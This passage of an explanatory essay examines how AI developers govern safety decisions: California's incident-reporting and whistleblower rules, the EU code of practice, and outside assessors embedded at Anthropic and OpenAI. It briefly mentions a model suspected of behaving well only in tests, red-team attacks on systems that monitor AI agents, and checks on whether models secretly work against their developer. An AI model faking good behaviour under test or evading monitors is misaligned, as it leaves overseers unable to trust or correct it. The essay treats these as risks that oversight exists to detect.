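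The law sets far fewer rules about who decides. A framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it widely inside the company, and the "internal governance practices" that make sure the company follows its own process. A company could apparently comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone, and the sections on frameworks don't require a deputy or an independent approver. The company must also explain its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each model, but the law sets no minimum.

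The law is stricter about reporting to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state therefore doesn't depend on one leader's willingness to share this information, though the company still writes the reports.

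The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further on responsibility. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: overseeing how the company manages them, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board or a similar independent body assurance that the risk management is adequate. This is close to the division of work that Schuett recommends, although the code doesn't require companies to set up an internal audit team.

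The code also expects companies to give these people enough money, staff and access to information. But each company chooses them, and a signatory could give most of the real influence to people who have worked together for fifteen years. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

### Protecting staff who report

All of these arrangements depend on somebody passing on bad news. Under California's law, a developer can't punish certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law itself. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

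According to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, the protection covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. The tester at Tarn who suspected that a model behaved well only in tests would probably qualify, but a programmer on the sales side who noticed the same thing might not. Even the tester might not be protected, because an unconfirmed suspicion may not give her reasonable cause to believe there is a specific danger. The law doesn't cover disclosures to outside assessors such as METR, so whether she could talk to them would depend largely on Tarn's own rules.

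Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety concerns and retaliation, and encourages staff to report a problem even if they aren't sure it counts as misconduct. The policy dates from January, and nine months later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The dismissals may have influenced what staff think is safe to say more than the policy did.

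Schuett suggests that staff could take their concerns to the internal auditors. An engineer whose research chief had threatened to fire her could speak to auditors who don't answer to him, and they could take the matter to the board. Since the auditors work for the company, she wouldn't have to reveal its secrets to an outsider. The arrangement would fail if the board did nothing, so she would still need the right to go to the attorney general.

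### Outside assessors inside the companies

Auditors and safety officers still work for the developer, and over time they may come to share its assumptions. Since October 2026, Anthropic has therefore given desks and company computers to six employees of METR, the evaluation non-profit. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

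Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and needs the company's approval to publish.

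Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank can't choose its examiners. No known law prevents Anthropic from ending the agreement.

METR has already produced results that Anthropic might have preferred not to see. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had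 understated the speed-up. That report had gone through Anthropic's internal reviewers and its two approvers, which is good evidence that outside reviewers can catch problems a company's own staff miss. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that METR's finding worried people who fear that AI will soon build more powerful AI by itself.

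In the same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI announced agreements with four *embedded assessors* on 16 November, and that it also counts these towards a commitment it made under a White House accord on superintelligence. Thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* includes most of the published terms.

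| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error | Not stated | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
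| Transluce | How good OpenAI's alignment tests are | Six weeks | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something its staff have said, Apollo can report the refusal. These protections are useful for a first attempt, but OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may interview freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. That requirement would probably deter an employee from reporting that a manager had hidden a test result.

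None of the four assessors can read Slack, where staff message each other, and thezvi points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce does hope to learn in early 2027 how test results affect model release decisions. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, thinks OpenAI is quietly withdrawing Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

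Time also limits outside assessments. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Four months is far better than six days, but an assessor who sees only the data the company has selected is less independent than they appear and may still repeat the company's mistakes.

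These assessors also have no say over releases. They can inform approvers and the public, which may embarrass a company into waiting. But a chief executive who read Apollo's report and released the model anyway would not break any known agreement.

### Delay, blame, leaks and capture

Developers have good reasons to resist more checks, most obviously delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months by finding faults in the methods. If a careless rival used that time to get ahead, the public might be no safer.

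Much of this delay is avoidable. Auditors can examine a company's test methods between releases, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The officer's 30-day halts would affect only a tenth of the safe models that Okell approved, so the average delay would be at most three days. Tarn could also require extra approvals only for models that cross a capability threshold. But the Columbia inquiry warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex, and that this complexity can itself cause failures.

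Sharing a decision can also diffuse blame. Three approvers may each read the test report less carefully because two others are reading it. If each became careless enough to approve 60% of unsafe models, a unanimity rule would let through 0.6³ = 21.6%, slightly more than Okell did alone. Tarn could guard against this by making each approver write and sign a verdict before seeing the others'. If a model then caused harm, the directors would know who had missed the warning and why. Tarn would do better to have each approver judge the whole case than to give each a separate question, such as whether the tests were sound or the safeguards strong enough. Separate questions would make responsibility even clearer, but nobody would be checking anyone else's answer.

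*Leaks* are harder to deal with, because every additional reader of a risk report could reveal how a model works or how to misuse it. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. In return for access, METR's team inside Anthropic has signed binding agreements and keeps its work from METR colleagues on other projects, according to Clubic. Internal auditors could examine the few secrets that outsiders can't, and the outsiders could check that the auditors did this properly. Some risk would remain, but letting only a small group see the evidence would make that group's mistakes harder to catch.

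The last objection is *capture*, in which checkers come to serve the people they are supposed to check. An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI often approves the individual members of assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal is a good sign, but few auditors could ignore the possibility of such an offer from a company they were auditing. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

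NASA's experience suggests that it matters who controls safety reviewers' budgets and contracts. In 2003, its safety offices still got their money from the programmes they checked, 13 years after government auditors had criticised the arrangement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has to approve the choice of outside reviewers for risk reports, and it could also decide whether METR stays. The OpenAI Foundation could do the same for OpenAI's assessors and pay them from its own funds. A chief executive who wanted to remove an awkward assessor would then need the trust's or the foundation's agreement.
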